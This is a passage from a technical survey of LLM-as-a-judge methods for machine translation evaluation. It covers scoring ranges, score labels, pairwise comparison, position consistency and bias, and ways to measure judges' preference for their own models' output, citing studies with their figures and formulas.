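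normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Compared with the range from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 normalized points, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. That average combines ordinary ranges with some that nobody would choose. Pooling the paper's counts for each range gives these figures:

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
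| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% |

For an ordinary range, about one score in ten moved this far. Rounding to the nearest whole number from 0 to 5 shifts a score by at most 10 normalized points, so rounding alone doesn't explain the movement on a fine scale such as 0 to 100. Some of the movement may be noise that would also appear if the judge used the same range twice.

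#### Odd upper limits

A further test used a 0 to 100 scale as the baseline. Switching to a scale of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5% of scores by more than 10 points, and switching to 3.7 to 4.7 moved 59.2% by that much. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That is a natural number to choose for a very good answer, but it normalizes to only 80. On the 3.7 to 4.7 scale, the most common score was 4.6, which normalizes to 90.

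The problem comes from a familiar number that lies some way below the maximum, not from decimals themselves. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 moved only 12.1% of scores. The judge often gave 2.0 there too, but 2.0 is so close to the top that it normalizes to about 95.

#### Which tasks and judges are most sensitive

Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks to compare types of task. On tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On tasks that need more judgment, the average was 19.9%. Instruction following was the highest of these at 26.0%, and writing was at 20.7%. None of the texts were translations or paraphrases, but scoring a translation is probably closer to scoring writing than to checking a math answer.

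Scores for English answers generally moved more when the judge's instructions were in Korean instead of English. On the open-ended requests, the share affected by the range from 0.74 to 1.48 rose from 28.8% to 53.8%. A team that writes its judge prompts in the target language should test the scale in that language.

Judges differed even more. When a 0 to 5 scale was compared with a 0.74 to 1.48 scale on science and math questions, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A larger model wasn't always much more stable, since 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's scores moved by that much.

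#### Prompt remedies

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One listed every permitted score. The other told the judge to give the maximum for a perfect answer, the minimum for a completely wrong one, and something in between for a partly correct one. This table shows how many scores still differed from the 0-to-5 baseline by more than 10 points:

| Task and range | Ordinary prompt | List of scores | Limits explained |
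|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH-500), 6.2 to 7.2 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Open-ended requests, 6.2 to 7.2 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| Instruction following, 6.2 to 7.2 | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Instruction following, 0.74 to 1.48 | 36.4% | 36.0% | 30.6% |

On every task and range, explaining the limits did at least as well as listing the scores. It almost solved the problem for math, but most of the problem remained for open-ended requests. Using a conventional range is a much simpler fix.

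On two benchmarks, the judge ranked eight answer-writing models in the same order on all six scoring ranges tested, even though the range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average score for open-ended requests by 9.8 points. A team comparing translation systems can therefore probably use any sensible range. But a publisher that sets a minimum score for release can't assume that the same translations will pass at 4 out of 5 and at 80 out of 100.

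### Which scale agrees best with people

Kim and colleagues measured how far scores moved, but not which scale brought them closest to human ratings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models gave only a number, and both students and models could use fractions. The researchers then measured absolute agreement between the average human score and the average model score.

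Across all items, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but the best scale varied between the six benchmarks, which had only 25 items each. In one of them, STS-B, the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, which is close to judging a paraphrase. The models' scores on STS-B were fairly consistent across scales, much more so than their scores for summaries and chat answers.

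The students changed scales along with the models. The finding therefore supports a 0–5 scale for a team that is about to collect new human ratings. It is less relevant to a team that already has ESA ratings from 0 to 100 and wants a judge to match them.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on data that included WMT translations. The study used small open models as judges and compared their rankings with human ones. Each range was best for at least one combination of model and dataset. Choosing the range and scoring method on one set of human-rated texts, then applying that choice to new texts, worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10. Weighted scores also did better than printed ones in most runs.

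*PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Eger, 2024), an older and larger study, also found no universal winner. It combined three ways of asking, 24 task descriptions and ten answer formats into 720 templates, which seven open models used to score translations and summaries without references. Among the best prompts for Llama 3 70B, 90.2% asked for verbal labels, such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous". For OpenOrca, only 8% did. Changing the range from "0 to 100" to "−1 to +1" could also change which model performed best. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results for individual models are mainly of historical interest.

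### Score labels and labelled answers

Choosing a scale also means choosing how to label and order its scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the usual list from 1 to 5 with other orders, letter grades and Roman numerals. The judge models wrote feedback before giving a score. The table shows the results on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model-written responses with human ratings. The last column is the Pearson correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings.

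| Version of the list | GPT-4o scores changed | Qwen3-8B scores changed | GPT-4o's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, the baseline | – | – | 0.615 |
| 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% | 0.623 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 34.9% | 0.630 |
| Letters, E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% | 0.606 |
| Roman numerals, i to v | 16.5% | 33.0% | 0.617 |

Many individual scores changed, but GPT-4o's agreement with people hardly did. The paper recommends trying letters or Roman numerals because they sometimes raised the correlation. But the gains are small and inconsistent, so ordinary numbers seem the better default, especially since a program can average them directly.

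Labelled answers had a larger effect. Adding a reference answer marked with a score of 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark, and their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.615 to 0.634. On a second benchmark, FLASK, it rose from 0.592 to 0.656. Part of the gain may come from repeated scoring, because the higher figures use a majority vote over three runs.

Reference answers with lower scores were less useful. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write and check reference answers worth 1 to 4 points. When the prompt contained one of these, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give other answers a similar score. A translation prompt with only one scored reference should therefore use one that deserves the top score. The test used chat and instruction data, where a good answer can take many forms. It doesn't show whether a scored reference translation would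 make a judge too strict about wording.

### When numbers alone are enough

Generating four digits takes much less computation than generating four explanations. The saving is largest with a model that doesn't reason first. Numeric-only answers also tend to be easier for a program to read. In their first round without worked examples, Leiter and Eger, many of whose templates asked for reasoning, couldn't extract a score from 12.7% of the answers. They filled each gap with the template's average score. Asking again, as GEMBA's program did, is better because an average can make a failure look like a normal rating.

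The main drawback of a numeric-only answer is that nobody can check the judgment behind it. If the judge gives "The dog ran outside" a 1 for accuracy, the number doesn't show whether the judge misread the German or confused the two ends of the scale. The user can ask for an explanation of low or borderline scores in a second request. This leaves the original scores unchanged, but the judge will write the explanation after the fact. An editor who needs to know what to fix should get an error list instead.

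A scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 5, with a short description of each score, is a sensible default. In the original GEMBA tests, GPT-4 did about as well with five stars or five classes as with scores out of 100. Short scales also make token probabilities easy to use, and averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities recovers much of the detail that whole numbers lose. Without those probabilities, even a scale of 0 to 100 will probably produce many ties.

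A team that already has human ratings from 0 to 100 should try both that scale and a short one on a sample. It should record the exact range it chooses and keep it fixed. If it later changes the range, it needs to set any release threshold again from human ratings.

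## Comparing two candidates, and which one comes first

The dog prompt scores one candidate at a time. A developer can make it pairwise by adding a second candidate and replacing the scale with three options: A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. Pairwise comparison helps most when two candidates would get the same score. In the previous section's example, "The dog raced outside" and "The dog walked outside" both got a 4 for accuracy, but a judge that reads them together can pick the first, because the German verb means "ran out."

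### What a direct choice adds and what it costs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by choosing between the two directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while the direct choices tied on only 3.9%. The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference ratings favored one answer. The direct choice picked that answer on 78.5% of these, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference between answers it had scored equally. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-5 gave each one, might have broken many of the same ties, but Landesberg compared only printed scores.

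A judge may also pick a winner when there is hardly any difference between the candidates. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored two answers separately, and the scores differed by an average of 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. When asked to compare the answers, it still chose winners, but its choices were often unstable.

Pairwise judging needs many more calls than scoring each output separately. With n systems, each source has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems make 45 pairs. For 1,000 sources, that is 45,000 calls instead of 10,000, or 90,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. To reduce the number of calls, a developer can compare only some of the pairs and rank the systems by their share of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

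Choosing the better of two translations also doesn't show how good either one is. "The dog stayed inside" is a better translation than "The cat stayed inside," but neither is fit to publish. A system's share of wins also depends on its opponents, so it can change when another system joins the comparison. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, avoids this by comparing every new system with the same fixed set of translations. This makes scores comparable over time, though they still measure quality only relative to that set.

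### Position consistency

*Candidate order* is which of the two candidates the judge reads first. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice after the candidates swap places:

position consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[vᵢ = vᵢ′]

N is the number of pairs, vᵢ is the judge's choice for pair i in the original order, and vᵢ′ is its choice after the swap. The bracket is 1 if both choices are the same candidate and 0 if they aren't. A judge that answers "A" both times has chosen two different translations, so the bracket is 0.

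A consistent judge can still be wrong. Suppose Judge 1 always picks the candidate with more letters, while Judge 2 picks the better one unless the two are close, and then picks whichever comes first.

| Candidate X | Candidate Y | Better | Judge 1, X first / Y first | Judge 2, X first / Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside | The dog stayed inside | X | Y / Y | X / X |
| The dog ran out | The dog is outside run | X | Y / Y | X / X |
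| The dog walked outside | The dog raced outside | Y | X / X | X / Y |
| The cat ran out | The dog ran outside | Y | Y / Y | Y / Y |

Judge 1 has a position consistency of 100% but is right in 2 of 8 choices, while Judge 2 has a position consistency of 75% and is right in 7 of 8.

Consistency also doesn't show which position a judge favors. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures this by how far the first candidate's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A judge that switches toward the first candidate as often as toward the second would score 0, even if it switched on 40% of the pairs.

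### FiRE: three choices combined into one

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports the most detailed test of pairwise judging on translation. The test covers 1,600 pairs of translations from English into Chinese and 1,600 from Russian into Chinese, produced by six systems. Three annotators compared each pair on faithfulness (accuracy), fluency and consistency of style, and gave an overall verdict. They could call a tie, and the majority decided. The annotators agreed fairly well.

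FiRE asks the judge about each aspect in a separate prompt, with a short analysis before each choice. It never asks which translation is better overall. A program works that out from the three choices:

1. The candidate that wins on more aspects wins overall.
2. If they win on equally many, the first aspect without a tie decides, in the order faithfulness, fluency, style.
3. If all three aspects are ties, the result is a tie.

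Suppose candidate A is "The dog is outside run" and candidate B is "The dog stayed inside." The judge should choose A for faithfulness and B for fluency, and might call style a tie. Each candidate has then won one aspect, so faithfulness breaks the tie and A wins. But if the judge also preferred B's style, B would win two to one, even though it means the opposite of the source. The order of priority only breaks ties, so a developer who can't accept serious errors of meaning would need a stricter rule.

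The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotators' overall choice, on pairs where they had a preference. COMET-Kiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference, and MT-Ranker is a model trained to choose between two translations.

| Method | English–Chinese | Russian–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, error lists | 41.5% | 37.6% |
| M-MAD, error lists with debate | 43.6% | 51.9% |
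| MT-Ranker-XXL | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| COMET-Kiwi-XXL | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one overall question | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FiRE | 65.3% | 70.1% |

FiRE came first in both directions, but the researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 as its judge because it did best of seven models on this same data, which inflates the result a little. For English–Chinese, most of FiRE's lead over the best trained metric came from comparing the candidates directly, and splitting the question into three aspects added only 1.0 point, or about 13 pairs. For Russian–Chinese, the single overall question did slightly worse than MetricX-24-XXL, and FiRE's whole lead over that metric came from splitting the question, which added 3.4 points. On a smaller Japanese–Chinese set, GPT-4o did better with the single overall question (85.1%) than with FiRE's rule (80.5%).

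#### Were the error-list judges at a disadvantage?

The error-list judges ran on weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo for GEMBA-MQM and GPT-4o mini for M-MAD, so Gao and colleagues reran them on other models. GEMBA-MQM did best with QwQ-32B, at 46.9% and 51.3%, but reached only 29.8% and 32.8% with DeepSeek-R1, the model used for FiRE's own figures. The team reran M-MAD only on GPT-4o, which lowered its agreement to 36.8% and 42.8%. The weaker models therefore don't explain the gap.

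Ties probably explain much of the low agreement from error lists. If a judge's error lists give both candidates the same penalty, the result is a tie, which counts as a miss on these pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a figure well below 50% suggests many ties. GEMBA-MQM's agreement on style was only 3.0% for English–Chinese, presumably because it rarely reported style errors. The comparison shows that direct choices separate more pairs, but it is weak evidence that error lists score the wrong translation higher.

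The gap was also much smaller on English–German pairs that the researchers ranked by human MQM penalties. GEMBA-MQM agreed with 63.5% of those rankings, and FiRE, this time using QwQ-32B, agreed with 66.3%. The trained metric xCOMET-XXL was higher than both at 67.9%.

Direct choices have the opposite problem on fluency and style, where the judges rarely called a tie. When annotators found two English–Chinese translations equally fluent, GPT-4o also rated them equal only 2.2% of the time. Ties were more common on faithfulness, where Gemini 2.0 Flash called a tie in 64.8% of its choices.

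### Choices that change while agreement stays the same

Gao and colleagues then swapped the order of the two candidates. Averaged over seven judges on English–Chinese, position consistency was 65.6% for faithfulness, 67.4% for fluency and 65.6% for style, so more than 30% of the choices changed. The judges also favored different positions. On style, GPT-4o chose the first candidate 70% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B chose the second 64% of the time.

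These are DeepSeek-R1's results on the English–Chinese pairs where annotators had a preference:

| | Position consistency | Agreement, original order | Agreement, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 68.6% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| Fluency | 74.4% | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| Style | 68.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

Agreement fell on every aspect but barely changed overall. One reason is that the overall winner is decided by majority, so a change on one aspect doesn't always change the result. If A wins all three aspects and one of them switches to B, A still wins two to one. The rows also cover different pairs. Annotators had a preference on style for only 466 pairs, compared with 1,317 overall, so a large drop on style can have little effect on overall agreement.

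The main reason is that the overall choices changed in both directions. A consistency of 76.5% means that about 310 of the 1,317 choices changed, but the number of correct ones rose only from about 860 to 868. Ignoring ties, about 159 choices must have gone from wrong to right and 151 from right to wrong. Stable agreement therefore doesn't show that individual choices are stable.

Judging each pair in both orders and combining the results did not raise agreement much. The best method, which decided each aspect using both orders before applying FiRE's rule, reached 65.9%. Accepting an overall winner only if it won in both orders lowered agreement to 54.1%, because every disagreement between the orders counted as a miss.

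Judging each pair in both orders shows a developer which choices not to trust. If the judge made the same choice in both orders on 76.5% of pairs, and was right in both orders on 54.1%, it was right on about 71% of the pairs where the orders agreed. On the pairs where its choice changed, either order alone was right only about half the time.

Models trained for this task have the same weakness. After the swap, MT-Ranker-XXL's agreement fell from about 61% to 41.9%.

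### Two translations in one prompt, with a report on each

Popov and colleagues tried a different kind of side-by-side judging as part of their study of error-listing prompts. They put two translations of the same source in one prompt, but asked for a separate error report on each instead of a choice. They also added a second translation to each worked example. The table shows how often the better of two English–Russian translations got the smaller MQM penalty:

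| Judge | One translation per prompt | Two per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 73.3% |

GPT-5.4's gain amounts to four of the 300 pairs and Gemini's to 16. All three models' separate scores for accuracy and fluency also ranked the translations better. Gemini's result for accuracy, for example, rose from 59.3% to 67.0%.

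Showing the judges two translations at once did not improve their F1 for finding errors. They marked fewer errors, though a larger share of their marks were right. Gemini's precision rose from 49.1% to 53.7%, but its recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. One possible reason is that judges focus on the differences between the translations and overlook errors that both share. An editor needs to know about those errors even though they don't affect the ranking.

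Putting two translations in one prompt cost about $75 per 10,000 segments with GPT-5.4, instead of $85. Reversing their order made no statistically significant difference.

### Why order mattered in one study and not the other

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Popov and colleagues report no figures for the reversal and no position consistency. If they compared only total scores, they could have missed changes that canceled out, as happened in FiRE's overall agreement. With 300 pairs, they could also have missed a small effect.

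Newer models may be part of the explanation, but some still have position bias. On chat answers, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.083 for GPT-5.4, which favored one position about 58% of the time.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on those chat answers. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the model's choice changed with the order, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second. A developer therefore can't rely on a bias measured on other texts.

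The separate reports are perhaps the most likely explanation. A judge that has to list the errors in each translation does most of its work before any comparison takes place, and a program then compares the penalties. Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025), in *TransEvalnia*, provide some support for this. They compared several ways of choosing the best translation:

- The judge chooses without written reasoning.
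- It evaluates all the translations in one prompt, then chooses.
- It evaluates each translation in a separate prompt, then reads all the evaluations and chooses.
- It does the same, but a program first interleaves the evaluations, so that the judge reads both accuracy evaluations, then both terminology evaluations, and so on.

Choosing without reasoning was generally the most sensitive to order, although it often agreed well with human rankings. Interleaving was the least sensitive in 10 of 14 comparisons, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English–Japanese news, the winner still changed for about 15% of the sources. Scoring each translation separately and comparing the averages removes the effect of candidate order completely, but it was weaker overall at picking the better translation.

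### What swapping and averaging can fix

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't remove position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same answers each time, with a reliability above 0.95, but had the strongest position bias of 21 judges, at 0.192. If one system's translations always came first, such a judge would give that system an advantage or disadvantage on every run.

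One remedy is to choose the order at random for each pair, which needs no extra calls. Over a large test set, neither system then benefits from its position. Individual choices can still depend on the order, so random order is suitable for ranking systems but not for picking the better of two translations of one sentence.

Judging each pair in both orders treats the two candidates symmetrically but doubles the number of judgments. When the two choices differ, developers usually call the pair a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points but made no significant difference for several other judges. On adversarial pairs with a clear right answer, it lowered every judge's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, because some of the discarded choices were correct.

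For a ranking of many texts, these lost choices may not matter much. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and turns the gap between two texts into a probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When the gap between two texts is 0, each wins half the time, so a model's choice may well change when their order is swapped. A changed choice suggests a real mistake when the gap is 3, because the stronger text should win 95% of the time. In tests of six models on school texts and student essays, most changes occurred on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B made the same choice in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers', at 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

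Gao and colleagues found no such pattern on translations. QwQ-32B, for example, was more consistent on pairs where the annotators disagreed about faithfulness (78.0%) than on pairs where they all agreed (60.3%). The studies define difficulty differently, though. Three annotators can all notice the same small flaw, so their agreement doesn't mean the gap in quality is large.

A team comparing translation systems can start by randomizing the order in which the judge sees each pair of translations, then swap a sample of pairs to see whether the ranking changes. A program that picks one of two translations for publication should have the model judge the pair in both orders. When the choices differ, the program can send the pair to a person or, if the stakes are low, publish either translation. It also needs a separate score or error list for the winner, because the better of two translations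 may still be bad.

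## Preference for the judge's own output

A team that translates with GPT-4o may also use GPT-4o to judge the translations. A judge shows *self-preference* when it overrates text from its own model. Some judges also overrate text from related models, such as earlier versions from the same company, which researchers call *family bias*. Either bias can lead the judge to rank the wrong system first.

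A high score for the judge's own text doesn't prove self-preference. The model may be the better translator, or the judge may be lenient with every system. The judge may also have helped to choose the text it is scoring.

### Separating self-preference from quality and leniency

In this invented example, the models behind two translation systems each score both systems from 0 to 100:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
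|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 84 |
| System B | 86 | 80 |

Judge A gives its own system six points more than Judge B does, which looks like self-preference. But Judge A also gives system B six points more, so it is just lenient. Judge A scores its own system four points above the other one, but so does Judge B, so those four points probably reflect quality. Subtracting one judge's gap from the other's removes both leniency and quality:

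(90 − 86) − (84 − 80) = 0

If Judge A had given its own system 93, the result would be 3. The table still wouldn't show which judge was biased, because the result would also be 3 if Judge B had added three points to system B's score. Identifying the biased judge requires human ratings or a judge unrelated to either system.

Strict scoring can mask a judge's preference for its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge named Terra gave its own answers raw scores 0.75 points lower than the comparison with other judges would suggest, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favorably than the rest of the panel did.

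A judge can appear to prefer its own output when its scores were used to select that output. Suppose system A writes five drafts of equal quality, and Judge A's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score will be about 4.7 points too high on average. If the system keeps that draft, Judge A will rate it higher by about that much than an equally lenient judge that had no part in the choice, even if Judge A has no preference for its own text. Tuning a system to the metric that ranks it causes a similar problem.

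### Comparing the judge with a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference with the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge that stands in for true quality. The judge compares its own model's text with another model's. Let δ be the true gap in quality and b the extra credit for the judge's own text. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, the judge picks its own text with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and an unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(δ). So

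DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Self-preference is the share of wins the judge gives its own text, minus the share the gold judge gives that text. A judge's general leniency mostly cancels out because it applies to both candidates. The gold judgment combined the choices of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the tested judges compared each pair in both orders.

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own chat answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, with a DBG score of −2.2 points. Without the gold judgment, the difference between the two models' ratings could be mistaken for self-preference by Qwen.

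Chen and colleagues also tested German–English translation on 500 sources sampled from WMT 2019. Llama 3.1 8B, judging its own translations against those of Qwen2.5-7B, had a DBG score of 2.5 points, or about 12 extra wins in 500. This is weak evidence of bias, because the gold judgment is itself imprecise. On 100 chat questions, it agreed with human choices only 74% of the time, and their win rates for the stronger model differed by 3 points (66% and 63%). An error of that size could produce the whole translation result.

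Large DBG scores are also hard to interpret when the judge is weak. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 on chat answers against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that guessed at random would give its own answers 50% of the wins. If the gold judges gave them 8%, it would score 42 without favoring its own answers. The 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but their lower scores may partly reflect better judging.

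The DBG score can also make a real bias look small when one system is much better. With b = 0.5, the score is 12.2 points for an even match (δ = 0) but only 1.8 for a lopsided one (δ = 3), because the judge's own text would win nearly every time even without the bias. The bias is best measured on systems of similar quality, where it is also most likely to change the ranking.

### Estimating the bias from many scores

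For judges that score one text at a time, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression that estimates leniency, quality and self-preference together. In slightly simplified notation, the score that judge j gives a text is

score = a + lⱼ + βⱼh + γⱼ·own + λ·family + d + e

Here a is a constant, lⱼ is the judge's leniency, h is the human score, and βⱼ is how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the self-preference. "Family" is 1 for other models from the same family, so λ is the family bias. Differences between aspects are captured by d, and e is the remaining error.

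For example, suppose a judge has βⱼ = 0.8 and γⱼ = 0.25, and the other terms are 0. If people give two texts 0.5 each, the judge should give the other model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own text 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Without the human scores, we couldn't tell whether the extra 0.25 reflected better quality or the judge's preference for its own output.

Nine models wrote 5,364 answers and summaries and then judged them. Three trained people also rated each text on six aspects. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own text, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favored text from their own model families.

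The self-preference was small, but so were the differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference. Most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. This is mildly encouraging for translation because, as in summarization, the source limits what a good text can contain. However, the summaries came from older datasets that the models may have seen in training.

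The regression treats the human scores as the measure of quality, which is a weakness. If people overlook some of a strong model's merits and the judge detects them, the extra credit looks like self-preference. Agreement among the three raters was low by Krippendorff's alpha (0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of unrelated models, and when they controlled for text length.

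A program can sometimes check the answer, which avoids the problem of noisy human ratings. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions such as "no commas" and computed

ratio = rate of wrongly passing the judge's own failures / average rate for unrelated models

A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is. Eleven of twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio can be very large when mistakes are rare, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the bias changes many scores.

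### Evidence from translation

#### GPT-4o and Qwen

In their pairwise study of translations into Chinese, Gao and colleagues had the November 2024 version of GPT-4o judge translations by the August 2024 version, and Qwen2.5-72B judge translations by Qwen2-72B. They compared how often each judge picked translations from its own series with how often other judges and the human annotators picked them. Both judges strongly tended to favor their own series on faithfulness, fluency and style, in translations from both English and Russian.

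GPT-4o's translations deserved some of that favor, since DeepSeek-R1 also ranked them first of the six systems. Comparing each judge with the other judges helps account for such differences in quality. The comparison with people is less clear because the annotators often called a tie on style and the judges rarely did. A judge that always names a winner will pick almost every system, including its own, more often than people do. The test also measures family bias, because each judge was a later version of the corresponding translator.

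#### Three judges on the same texts

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, report much smaller effects. Their benchmark has models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three judges score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. To remove quality, the researchers took each judge's score for a text and subtracted the average score of the other two judges:

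rⱼ = sⱼ − (sₖ + sₗ)/2

They then compared the judge's average r for texts from its own maker with its average r for all other texts. A judge that is always lenient has a higher r in both groups, so its leniency doesn't affect the difference between them either.

| Judge | Raw gap, same maker | Gap after controls, same maker | Gap after controls, exact same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.284 | +0.007 | +0.022 |
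| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.355 | +0.027 | +0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.181 | −0.001 | +0.036 |

The first two columns cover all the sentences, and the last covers only the 50 hardest. Most of the raw gap came from translation quality, since these companies' models tend to translate well. The controls removed more than 90% of Gemini's gap, but Gemini was still the only judge with a clear preference for its maker's models.

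All three judges slightly favored output from their own exact model, with a pooled effect of +0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). Since only one of the three judges can be the model that wrote the text, the bias adds about 0.01 to the panel's average. The systems' average scores on the hardest sentences spanned about 1.7 points, so the bias would matter only for systems that were almost tied.

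The pooled figures for the same maker need more caution. Burkert and colleagues report +0.025 on all sentences and +0.034 on the hardest. An average of the judges' effects on the hardest sentences couldn't be as high as +0.034, because the largest effect for any single judge was +0.024. Pooling may have reintroduced some of the differences in leniency between judges.

This method also can't detect a bias that all three judges share. If they all score wording typical of language models half a point too high, the subtraction cancels out the error. The judges also compared English with English, so the results may not apply to a judge that compares a translation with a source text in another language.

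#### The Sanskrit translation system

Bhardwaj and colleagues report a far larger gap, but their design can't show how much of it is self-preference. Their Sanskrit system used Gemma models as translators and another copy of Gemma as an internal judge, which scored drafts and chose among them. GPT-4o mini scored only the finished translations. On a scale of 100, Gemma's scores were higher for all twelve versions of the system, by 1.9 to 6.8 points. Here are five of the versions:

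| Version | GPT-4o mini's score | Gemma's score minus GPT-4o mini's |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, with notes on the grammar | 85.23 | 1.94 |
| One draft | 85.27 | 2.84 |
| Grammar notes, plus a step that restores omitted words | 85.91 | 4.49 |
| Full system | 85.90 | 5.43 |
| Best of five drafts | 85.58 | 6.79 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, but a judge that scores all translations generously would produce the same pattern. Gemma and GPT-4o mini never both scored translations by an unrelated model, such as system B in the first example, so the results don't show how lenient Gemma is.

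Selection probably explains much of the variation between versions. Going from one draft to the best of five raised the score given by GPT-4o mini by 0.3 points and the score given by Gemma by 4.3. Gemma models wrote the text in both versions, so a fixed preference for Gemma's writing would have raised both versions' scores equally. Choosing the draft with the highest Gemma score would produce a larger rise in Gemma's scores.

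Selection may not explain the whole gap. In a version without the loop that critiques and rewrites weak drafts, the step that restored omitted words also widened the gap from 1.94 to 4.49 points. A second pass by Gemma may have made the text more typical of Gemma, which would be a sign of self-preference.

A better test would have both judges score single, unselected drafts by Gemma and by an unrelated translator. If Gemma scored both sets of drafts 2.8 points higher than GPT-4o mini did, the gap would be leniency. If Gemma scored only its own drafts 2.8 points higher and the judges agreed on the others, that would be evidence of self-preference, although GPT-4o mini could also be scoring Gemma's style unusually low. In either case, Bhardwaj and colleagues were sensible to report only GPT-4o mini's scores, because a judge that helps to choose the text shouldn't also grade it.

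### Why a judge might favor its own text

A judge usually isn't told who wrote a text, so it must be reacting to something in the text itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges favor text they find predictable. The standard measure is *perplexity*:

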